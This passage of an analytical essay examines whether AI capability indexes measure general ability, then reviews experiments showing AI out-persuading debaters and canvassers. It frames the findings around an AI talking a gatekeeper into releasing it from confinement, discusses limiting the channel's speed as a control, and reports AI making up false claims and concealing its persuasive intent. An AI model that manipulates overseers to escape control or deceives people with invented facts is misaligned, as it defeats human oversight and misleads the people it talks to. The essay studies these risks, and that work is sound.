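If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, there is only about a 61% chance that Claude Fable 5 is really ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI. The best ECI score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the gap equals about three weeks of progress. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are also roughly tied.

### What a general factor is

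An index makes most sense if models that do well on one test also do well on the others. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 if they lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed that one general ability explains this. A general factor summarizes this pattern statistically, whether or not Spearman's explanation is right.

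The simplest way to find one is principal component analysis. Imagine a chart with a dot for each model, placed further right the higher it scores on one test and further up the higher it scores on another. If the tests correlate, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is its overall score. With twelve tests the cloud has twelve dimensions, but the method is the same. The component's share of variance is the fraction of the total spread that lies in that direction.

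This share is easy to calculate if all the tests correlate equally. Suppose there are $K$ tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at $r$. The total variance is $K$. The sum of a model's scores has a variance of $K+K(K-1)r$, because each test contributes 1 and each of the $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs contributes $r$. Giving every test a weight of $1/\sqrt{K}$ instead of 1 divides that by $K$, so the variance along the first component is $1+(K-1)r$. Its share is

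$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve AI benchmarks and a first principal component that explained 79.4% of the variance. These are nearly the same finding, because if every pair of twelve tests correlated at $r=0.79$, the first component would explain about 81% of the variance.

In the formula, the first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests, so shares from different studies are hard to compare. If every correlation is 0.5, the share is 62.5% with four tests but only 54% with twelve. Several studies use factor analysis, a related method that gives different percentages because it separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test.

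A large first component doesn't show why the tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Similarly, a consumer price index summarises thousands of prices but doesn't cause them. Psychologists have argued for over a century about why tests correlate, and some think it is because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

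### How many factors do AI benchmarks have?

Burnell and colleagues (2023) applied these methods to 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, according to Zhu's review. Across 591 models and 12 tests, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They still concluded that "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what the tests measured, because the models' results looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

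The newer studies also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyses ten common benchmarks before introducing its own tests. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six possible structures for the results on a public leaderboard. The best of the six combines a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark.

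| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with about 66% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | General factor plus one for each benchmark |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component with 79.4% |

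Some of these studies have fewer independent data points than models. Many of the 4,000 leaderboard entries, for example, are modified versions of a few base models. The number of factors depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu mentions another 2026 study that used a more permissive rule and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

Krakauer asks whether the general factor is getting weaker. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, it accounted for 64%. Krakauer suggests that models had begun to specialise, some getting better at long chains of reasoning and others relying more on knowledge from training.

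That may be true, but four models are too few to show it. Even if four tests were unrelated, giving them to only four models would on average produce a first component that explains more than half of the variance by chance. Krakauer accepts that this last group is too small to test. A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, is better but still weak evidence. It shows a smaller fall, from 92% to 77% by September 2024.

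Krakauer's other argument for specialisation is that 7 of the 10 correlations become negative when the first component is removed, as would happen if models had to give up one ability to gain another. But removing that component tends to produce negative correlations even without a trade-off, because a model that scores above its overall level on one test has to score below it on others. With five equally correlated tests, every remaining correlation would be −0.25, so Krakauer's average of −0.24 isn't evidence of specialisation. A few correlations are much stronger, such as −0.80 between a test of school arithmetic and one of graduate science, so there may still be some specialisation.

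Zhu's study is larger and more careful, and Zhu fixed its hypotheses in advance. It started with 548 entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, where the same model can appear several times with different amounts of reasoning. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, but the main results use only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate professional work or tasks that require using tools. These four didn't form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had chosen, and one factor was enough for all twelve.

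Zhu then hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and tried to predict the models' scores on it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven scores explained about 77% of the variance, while three factors explained about 81% and reduced the squared error by about a sixth. Three factors were also better, on average, at predicting the other eight benchmarks. The advantage held for linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

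The 77% is the best argument for using an index. A buyer who knows only a model's average can make a good guess about its score on a test that the average didn't include. Epoch AI found something similar with a different set of benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. But these are all predictions of one benchmark score from others, and most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, coding or office work.

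### Why the scores go up together

Part of the correlation exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models released at the same time, but both improve steadily from one generation to the next. If differences between generations account for three quarters of the variance in each skill, the two will correlate at 0.75 across all models. With twelve such skills, the first principal component would account for 77% of the variance, even though models that were above their generation's average on one skill would be no more likely to be above it on the others.

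Release dates matter for real benchmarks, but they don't fully explain the correlations between scores. Zhu found that they account for about half of the variation in the main factor ($R^2=0.505$). Adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of the fall is very uncertain and its 95% interval includes zero. In Krakauer's data, a similar adjustment lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations between tests stayed positive. A good part of the general factor therefore remains after adjustment. Still, the index is probably less informative for choosing between two current models than a chart covering several years makes it look.

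Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor on another public leaderboard is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation on that leaderboard from 0.64 to 0.48.

These adjustments probably remove some real ability along with the distortion. Scores may correlate across tests because larger size and better training make models more capable in general. Adjusting for size is a bit like comparing students' knowledge after adjusting for their years of schooling. The result shows who learned more than expected, but it leaves out the knowledge that those years typically produce.

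Shared training data is harder to adjust for. Most language models learn from overlapping internet text, and Krakauer points out that this could make benchmark scores correlate without any shared reasoning ability. A model that has learned from more of the same web pages will know more about both chemistry and history. If so, the general factor mostly measures how much the models have learned.

Companies also know which tests buyers look at. A company that works on all the popular benchmarks will raise all its scores, and this will look like general ability even if the model hasn't improved at anything else. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, so its index may overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers who publish their models' weights optimise for benchmarks more aggressively.

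In the worst case, the training data contains the test itself, as can happen with IQ tests. Kearns also describes studies in which rephrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. Changing the names wouldn't affect the answers of someone who understood the arithmetic.

Some tests keep their questions private, like the 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA, but training on test material may affect the ranking of models less than expected. Zhu describes a related study of an index that tracks the price of AI, adjusted for quality. Removing the benchmarks that showed signs of training on test material barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but it changed the index's yearly trend a lot. This makes sense if most companies' models have seen similar material. An index could then rank the models correctly while overstating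 how good they all are, which would matter a great deal when comparing them with people.

All of these worries are about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Kearns observes that users care whether a model can do mathematics, including the mathematics in their tax returns, and don't really care about its score on a mathematics benchmark. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity. Combining many tests can cancel out errors specific to individual tests, but not an error they all share.

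### Where people fit on the scale

Even if the general factor is real and an index measures it perfectly, the index would rank AI models against each other without showing whether any of them is smarter than a person.

An ability that all AI models lack, or that they all have equally, contributes nothing to a general factor among AI models, however important it is in a comparison with people. The same would be true of a general factor of car performance. Top speed, acceleration and engine power probably correlate well among cars, so one could calculate such a factor and use it to pick the best car. Climbing stairs would not contribute to it, because no car can do it and there is no variation to explain. A person would score terribly on this factor but climb stairs better than any car.

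One could add people to the index by giving them the same tests, but their scores would be comparable with those of AI systems only if the tests measured the same thing in both groups. For example, an English vocabulary test ranks native speakers by the size of their vocabulary, but it ranks French beginners by how much English they have learned. The test works well within each group, but anyone who used it to compare the two would wrongly conclude that the French beginners know few words in any language.

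Haznitrama and colleagues provide some direct evidence on this. They gave ten AI models, from GPT-5's generation and earlier, adapted versions of three psychological tests and compared the results with those of small groups of people. In one test, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their own moves and 0.98 when they could see a full history, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full history, but several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on pictures alone and 0.99 when text described the same situation, which suggests that it had trouble using information it had already been given.

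The results on a test of visual patterns differ even more. People get about 81% right with pictures, but nine volunteers got only 43% right when the patterns were made of letters and symbols, again in multiple-choice form. The models did better with symbols. Epoch AI's formula gives each benchmark a single difficulty, $D_b$, for everyone who takes it. If pictures are easier for people and symbols are easier for models, no single pair of difficulties is right for both groups, and a person's score on the combined scale would depend heavily on how many picture puzzles the scale included.

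The samples of people were tiny, and newer models may differ less from people. The study hints at this, since the two models whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses resembled that of people, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were among the strongest. The other eight showed no resemblance, or did relatively well where people did badly. Comparing people and AI may still be possible, but someone has to check each test first, and an index score alone is no substitute for that check.

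### Do the indexes test persuasion?

None of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index measures persuasion. AutomationBench-AA has a "Sales" category, but it checks whether records in simulated business apps end up in the right state, not whether a customer made a purchase. AA-Briefcase gives some credit for presentation, but its judges are other AI models that compare two documents and have no position to defend or stake in the result.

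Epoch AI's list of 59 benchmarks includes chess puzzles, mathematics, programming, computer use and at least one test of writing. None of the names suggests persuasion, although it is hard to tell from names such as DTBench and LMCA what those benchmarks test. Persuasion would also be awkward to include because Epoch AI needs scores between 0 and 1, and it isn't obvious what a perfect score would be. That depends on whom the model has to persuade and of what.

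So two models with identical scores on either index could differ greatly in how persuasive they are. The index might still predict persuasiveness, since it predicts many things it doesn't contain, but how well depends on the correlation between the two. Suppose a model scores two standard deviations above average on an index. If the correlation is 0.73, which is typical for a pair of benchmarks in Epoch AI's set, the best guess is that the model is about 1.5 standard deviations more persuasive than average, with a 95% range from about 0.1 to 2.8. If the correlation is only 0.3, the best guess is 0.6, and the range runs from −1.3 to 2.5, nearly as wide as it would be without the index score.

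There is no good reason to assume the higher figure. The 0.73 comes from tests that mostly have right answers, which persuasion usually lacks, and size and training may affect persuasion and mathematics differently. Zhu notes that a benchmark for an ability the other tests don't yet cover needs to be compared with something outside the leaderboard. For persuasion, the obvious criterion is whether real people change their minds.

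This is a reason not to treat a high index score as evidence that a model could talk its way out of confinement, or a low score as reassurance that it couldn't. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even though they are very capable in their own field, and a model trained mainly to persuade could be one of them. Poor results in physics, for example, would not make it safe to let a gatekeeper chat with such a model.

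Even if scores on the index correlated perfectly with persuasiveness, they would only show how the models ranked against each other, not how they compared with people. The models could all be worse at persuasion than a good car salesman, or all better.

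## How well AI systems persuade in experiments

Researchers can compare an AI system directly with a good salesman by having both talk to members of the public and measuring whose listeners change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark describes, which included 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They recruited debating champions and professional fundraisers rather than car salesmen, and AI beat them all. Only a year earlier, a review of such comparisons had found no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

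### Debaters, canvassers and a control chat

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy position on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. The software then paired the participant at random with an AI, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The two exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, typically six over 14 minutes, and the participant rated the position again. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

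The neutral chat is the control. People's answers drift a little when someone asks them the same question twice, so the researchers count only the shift beyond the control group's. If agreement rises by 15 points after a persuasive conversation and by 2 after a neutral one, the effect is 13 percentage points (pp). This is an average, so it could mean that everybody moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest didn't move.

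The researchers worked hard to find good human opponents. They started with ordinary workers from Prolific, a recruitment website. To find more talented ones, they held a four-round tournament for 1,154 other workers and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted to choose the ten policy positions, and the researchers paid them to spend about eight hours researching the issues. The best persuader in each group except the ordinary workers won £1,000.

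In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. A third experiment included 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

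| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

AI's 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters is based on AI's average over all three experiments. Based only on the AI conversations in the debaters' own experiment, the lead is 6.0 pp. The 4.1 pp lead over coached debaters also comes from within one experiment, so AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 pp when the debaters were coached. But the debaters themselves improved by only about 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance.

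No individual seems to have matched AI either. The researchers estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two experiments, and the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 pp, 4.0 pp below AI. This evidence is limited because persuaders averaged only 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on the group, which is too few to measure one person's skill well. The statistical model compensates by pulling each estimate towards the group's average, so a brilliant persuader would look more ordinary. A second analysis without this adjustment found that 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI, whereas luck alone would have produced about 16 if everybody had been as good as AI. A whole group of debaters who can beat AI is therefore unlikely, but the experiments could have missed one or two exceptional people.

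AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Of the people who opposed the position beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. That is a striking figure for a conversation of about 15 minutes, though people could give up these opinions without losing anything.

### More words, more claims

AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. Over a whole conversation, AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

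To see how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down. In the second experiment, one version waited about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to about the length of a debater's. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day to bring the running average back to the debaters' length. The slowed AI had no measurable lead over the coached debaters (0.0 pp, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6) and was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the same models at full speed.

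Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Both ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much, though it seemed more human to them.

The researchers think persuasiveness depends on how many checkable factual claims a persuader makes, such as a statistic or the result of a policy in another country. AI made about 37 of these per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

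If the logarithm is what matters, each doubling of the claims adds the same amount, and one can check whether this explains the disappointing result of coaching. The debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and 54% more after it. Going from 3 claims to 37 takes about 3.6 doublings. AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 pp, so each doubling is worth about 1.7 pp. An increase of 54% is 0.62 of a doubling, and should add

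$$0.62 \times 1.7 \approx 1.0 \text{ pp},$$

which is what the debaters gained. Coaching taught them to do what AI does, but they couldn't do nearly enough of it. To match AI's 37 claims in under 300 words, a debater would have to fit in a new claim every seven or eight words.

The slowed AI's result fits the theory less well. It made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with four or five for the coached debaters, so by the same arithmetic it should have beaten them by about 2 percentage points, but it only tied. A debater's claim may persuade more than an AI's, perhaps because the debater picks it more carefully. Slowing the AI also changed the length, timing and number of claims at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In a statistical comparison, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is some reason to favour claims as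 the explanation.

It isn't clear why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first explanation resembles a commenter's theory about the box games, which is that gatekeepers go wrong by adding up considerations that the AI selected for them.

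These results also bear on Vinge's prisoner, who thinks far faster than the jailers. Speed does seem to help in a conversation, but more of it would probably add little. A typical conversation lasts 14 minutes, and reading 1,900 words at an ordinary pace takes about eight of them. The participant also has to write replies, which leaves little time to read more.

### True claims and false ones

False claims worked about as well as true ones. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims ($R^2$ of 0.75 rather than 0.89). Participants could barely tell when their partner was misleading them. The share of a partner's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from the false claims as from the true ones.

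An earlier and larger set of experiments directly tested whether lying makes AI more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims than when they simply told it to use facts and evidence, but it wasn't any more persuasive.

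The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, one of the researchers, guesses that a chatbot under pressure to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

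People mostly don't notice invented claims, so if developers reward a system only for changing minds, little in its training discourages it from making claims up when it runs out of true ones. The 2025 researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training from their experiments would shift opinions by 15.9 percentage points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims would be false.

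People may be harder to fool when they earn money for being right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. A partner in a chat window tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was the right one about half the time. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding. The table gives the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the partner's answer.

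| Partner argues for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |

The roughly two-to-one gap between these figures overstates how much more persuasive truth was than deception, because the figures include people who would have picked the advised answer anyway. Suppose that quiz takers working alone would get 70% of the questions right. Claude's honest advice would then have raised correct answers by about 19 points, and its dishonest advice would have raised wrong answers by about 16. The 70% is only illustrative, but the point holds for any quiz that people can partly do by themselves. Claude's bigger lead at deception also has a simple explanation, since both partners' figures for honest advice were already 85% or higher,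 which left little room for a lead.

The AI became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human partners didn't. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. In the policy conversations, participants never found out whether a claim was true, and they had nothing to gain or lose either way.

The two groups of researchers also disagree about style. Liu and colleagues suspect that AI persuades because it expresses more conviction than people do. In the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer words expressing certainty or emphasis than the humans did, but also fewer expressing doubt. Adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its lead. Conviction may matter more in a quiz, where someone who doesn't know the answer has to decide whether to trust somebody who seems to know it.

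### Bigger models or better training?

If AI persuades by recalling facts quickly, one would expect bigger models to be better at it, because they know more. The 2025 experiments found that they are, but only slightly. When the models had all had the same training in conversation, the larger ones were reliably more persuasive. Over all the models, the estimated gain in percentage points from using $k$ times as much computing power to train a model was

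$$\text{gain}=1.59\times\log_{10}k.$$

Ten times the computing power adds about 1.6 pp, and a hundred times adds about 3.2.

Companies can get more than that from post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o, in August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers believe were the same size. The newer one was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive in a direct comparison. According to the formula, matching that gain through size alone would take about 160 times the computing power. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both thought to be much larger. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness.

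The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade, using two methods. Training a model to imitate the most successful past conversations made no measurable difference to its persuasiveness. For the other method, they used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift somebody's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 percentage points to about 9, as much as the older GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop.

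The researchers' instructions to the model also mattered. They compared eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or simply be as persuasive as possible. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for simply asking the model to be persuasive. Moral appeals did worse than that simple request. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

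The effect of size suggests that models become somewhat more persuasive as they improve generally. But a laptop model can catch up with a leading one, and two versions of the same model can differ by 3.5 percentage points, so a general index score is a poor substitute for a test of persuasion when judging which system could argue its way past a gatekeeper.

### Why earlier studies found a tie

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared how well AI and people persuade, with 17,422 participants in total. To compare studies that used different scales, it expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02, slightly in AI's favour but not statistically distinguishable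 from zero.

This doesn't contradict the 2026 experiments. Five of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old, and the newest model in any of the twelve was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven comparisons, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. A single short message also gives AI no chance to produce more text than its opponent.

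The results of the seven studies varied much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the format and the topic together accounted for about 82% of this variation. But with only twelve comparisons, several factors together can fit the data well by luck, and none of the three was statistically significant by itself. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if AI was level with people at writing short messages and has since surpassed them in conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) interprets the evidence the same way.

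### Donations and signatures

Agreeing with a policy on a scale is easy, and many people who say they support a cause do nothing for it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ended their 2026 series with an experiment on donations. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023.

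Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations from participants' bonuses by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence, 14.7 pence more than the canvassers. More people donated after talking to AI, and those who donated gave more. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including empathy.

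The researchers describe AI as more than three times as effective as human canvassers, which is true of the extra money each raised compared with the control group. If the control group had given an average of 30 pence (a made-up figure), people who talked to AI would have given about 51 pence and those who talked to a canvasser about 37. The charity would have received only about 1.4 times as much per person from the AI group as from the canvasser group.

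Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the experiment's claims are overstated, since raising fractions of a pound may have little to do with real fundraising. The firm's past results support this worry, as it raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Persuading a stranger to give £36.50 of their own money is different from persuading them to give up part of a bonus they have just received. Canvassers also usually speak to people rather than type to them. But the money in the experiment was real, and the same limits applied to both sides.

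In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

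In a 2025 experiment, a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, in March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points, from about 21% to about 40% according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026). The second experiment used newer models, but it also changed the instructions and two of the petitions, so the larger increase doesn't show that the models had become more persuasive. Both experiments show that AI can get people to act, but neither included human persuaders, so they don't show that AI is better at this than a person.

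The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when, where and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among all the methods raised it by 23.7. The approaches that changed more minds did not get more signatures in either experiment.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. Their evidence is suggestive but not strong, because with about a thousand people per strategy, chance alone would move each signing rate by around 1.5 points, a good part of the difference between the strategies. If all eight strategies work about equally well, their ranking by signing rate is mostly luck and wouldn't be expected to match any other ranking.

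They also found that AI changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Many of the extra signatures therefore came from people who already agreed but needed prompting to sign. A gatekeeper who secretly thinks the AI deserves its freedom might be in a similar position, but one who is firmly against releasing it would have to change their mind and then act on it.

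### What remains ten months later

The comparison with debaters and canvassers had a follow-up in September 2026. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the positions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger.

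About 15% of AI's effect therefore survived. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect kept only 40% of its size every month, about a ten-thousandth of it would be left after ten months. Comparing different experiments is risky, but it seems that most of the effect disappears in the first weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

The small part that lasted is some evidence that the original effects were real. Participants who had only been trying to please the researchers would have had little reason to remember, most of a year later, which answer the researchers wanted. But when the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable lasting influence on how much people donated.

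The fading of a persuasive effect matters a great deal to a political campaign, which needs people to hold an opinion until election day, but much less when a person acts at once and can't undo the action. A signature stays on a petition after the signer has lost interest. SoundLogic had already lost the box game by the time the wish to let the AI out passed.

### In what sense is this superhuman?

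Superhuman persuasion was defined earlier as persuasion clearly better than that of the best human persuaders in a stated setting. Here the setting is a short text conversation about a policy or a small donation between strangers, one of whom the researchers pay to take part. AI beat every group of people it faced in this setting, including world champions who had chosen the issues themselves. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the AI Security Institute's review of two years of experiments with more than 80,000 participants, similarly limits its claim to short text conversations.

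The debaters and canvassers may not have been the best human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better, and that people may listen more to somebody they already know. Nobody recruited confidence tricksters, whose skills would be closer to those an AI would need to talk its way out of confinement. Competitive debaters learn to argue a case well, which is only one of those skills. But AI's lead was just as large in the 71% of human conversations where the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts.

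The rules of the chat also handicapped the human persuaders somewhat. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. Tuxedage, by contrast, had scripts ready for the box games. A debater with prepared paragraphs could send far more claims per conversation and might close much of the gap.

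Linch divides persuasive ability into four levels: the typical person, the typical professional, the best humans and the superhuman. Linch places current AI between the first two, much lower than the experiments alone would suggest. This is partly because Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships, holding people's attention and influencing whole populations, which these experiments barely tested. Linch also gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved so far outside the laboratory. Tadepalli calls the leading models superhuman, but only "on paper".

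These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different settings. A long text conversation with a stranger is close to what a gatekeeper at a terminal would face, so the experiments are more relevant to confinement than to diplomacy or comedy. They tested models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced. The newer models may well persuade better, although the weak effect of model size suggests that this depends on how companies have trained them.

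The more important qualification is that the AI's lead came from saying more in a quarter of an hour than any human could. When limited to a debater's pace, it was about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion. An organisation that confines an AI controls the channel and could impose the same limit, roughly fifty words every minute and a half. The gatekeeper would then face something like an elite debater, but the limit would also slow down the AI's useful answers.

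## Would a gatekeeper be as easy to persuade as a study participant?

The participants in these experiments had agreed to spend 15 minutes discussing a subject in which most of them had little at stake. Outside the laboratory, Tadepalli finds no evidence that AI persuades people on anything like the scale the results would suggest. Whether a gatekeeper would also be hard to persuade depends on the reason. If AI fails to persuade voters because they hold firm opinions, a gatekeeper with firm instructions should be hard to persuade too. But the reason may be that voters never read its messages, which wouldn't protect a gatekeeper who has to read them.

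### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli's main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. If the ads had caused a late swing, Republicans should also have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) adds that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads.

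The ads are weak evidence about persuasion in conversation, though. A viewer can't argue with an ad or ask it for more facts, and AI's lead over people in the experiments came from long exchanges full of facts. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, either.

Chatbots that text voters are a better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns give a language model approved material and have it hold thousands of conversations a day, mostly to learn what voters care about but sometimes to change their minds. Tadepalli, citing this report, says that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

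Other campaigns had similar trouble. Before a state Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million Wisconsin voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The candidate won by a wide margin, and 10,000 conversations can't have contributed much to it.

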